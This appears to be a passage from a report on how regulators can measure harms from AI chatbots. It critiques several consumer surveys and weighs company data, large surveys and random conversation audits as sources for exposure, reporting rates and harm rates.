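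Uswitch, a price-comparison service, asked about consequences, which is closer to what a regulator needs. Advanced Television's *Research: 5m+ Brits harmed by AI chatbot advice* (2026) lists financial losses (25%), health scares (24%) and embarrassment (30%) among the problems. The poll's total of over 5 million people harmed seems to be 23% of the 43% of adults who had asked a chatbot for personal advice. A stricter definition of harm would give a much smaller total. If the 25% refers to the people who had a problem, about 1.4 million lost money, and the published results don't show how much they lost or whether anyone checked that the chatbot was to blame.

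The Malwarebytes poll best illustrates the attribution problem. Half of respondents said they had met an AI-driven scam, but 85% said they could no longer tell real content from AI-generated content (Help Net Security, *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated content*, 2026), so many must have guessed whether AI was involved. Malwarebytes (2026), which sells security software, also reports that 16% had received a call in the cloned voice of someone they knew and that one in ten had been the subject of explicit images made without their consent. One in ten American adults would be about 27 million people, which is hard to believe.

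Better survey questions would help uncover harms that people can see. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, showed 960 Americans scenarios about an invented chatbot, based on reported incidents. Participants widely recognised failures visible in the chatbot's output, such as made-up facts, but often missed those caused by the developer's earlier choices, such as how to collect data. Survey designers can use scenarios like these to ask respondents whether something similar has happened to them, but should not expect them to know why.

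Some AI systems affect people who don't know about them. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, only 24% of people had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Asking people who don't know about these systems whether AI had harmed them would produce a low, meaningless number. An interviewer could instead ask whether a lender had refused them, and request permission to check with the lender how it made the decision.

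### What company data, surveys and audits would add

In the example of the doubled reports, the regulator lacked reliable figures for exposure, the reporting rate and the harm rate. Company data, surveys and random audits are each better for estimating one of these than the other two.

Company data are the best source for measuring exposure. A developer knows how many conversations its chatbot held, and could break the number down by country, product version and topic. Its estimates of harm call for more caution. OpenAI has warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures for rare events. When a developer replaces the software that flags harmful conversations, the count can also change even if the amount of harm hasn't. A regulator could require the developer to run the old and new software on the same month's conversations, which would show how much of the change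 came from the switch. Without that comparison, a company's figures may be no more stable over time than counts of news reports.

Surveys are best for finding out whom people told. They also reach people harmed by several companies' products, or by a model running on someone's own computer, where no developer has a log. But they need to be large. Distinguishing a 5% reporting rate from a 10% rate takes about 200 people who were harmed. If 1% of adults had been harmed, a survey would need about 20,000 respondents, roughly four times as many as Gallup surveyed about scams.

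Random audits can measure the harm rate directly. Suppose auditors read 30,000 randomly chosen conversations from the second year of the example. They would expect to find about 40 harmful ones if the reporting rate had stayed at 5%, and about 20 if it had doubled. Chance would seldom hide a difference that large, so the regulator could tell whether the chatbot had become safer. It could also estimate the reporting rate. If the auditors found 20, there were about 1,000 harmful conversations that year, of which roughly 10% were reported to the regulator.

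Because the regulator draws the sample at random, it doesn't have to argue that the sample is typical, the way researchers had to with Arthur Andersen's former clients. The auditors still have to agree on what counts as harmful, and two of them should read some of the same conversations to measure how often they disagree. They would also miss harm that occurs after a conversation ends, which only interviews with users could reveal.
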